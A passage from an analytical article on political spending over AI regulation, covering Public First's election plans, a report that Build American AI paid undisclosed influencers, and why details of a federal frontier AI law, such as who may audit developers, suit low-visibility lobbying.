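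Public First also plans to stay involved in elections. Carson told Politico "We showed our might", though the network spent more than half of its money on a candidate who lost. Each side can now cite the other's fundraising when it asks donors for money, so neither is likely to stop while the other continues.

If Culpepper is right, the opponents' better option is to return to subjects that few voters follow. They have already tried less visible methods. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, accused Build American AI of promoting the industry's message through influencers who didn't disclose it. That campaign was exposed, but ordinary lobbying over a law's details is less likely to attract public attention. A federal frontier law would leave an agency to decide who may audit a developer and what counts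 as a serious incident, and both subjects would be hard to explain in a 30-second campaign ad.
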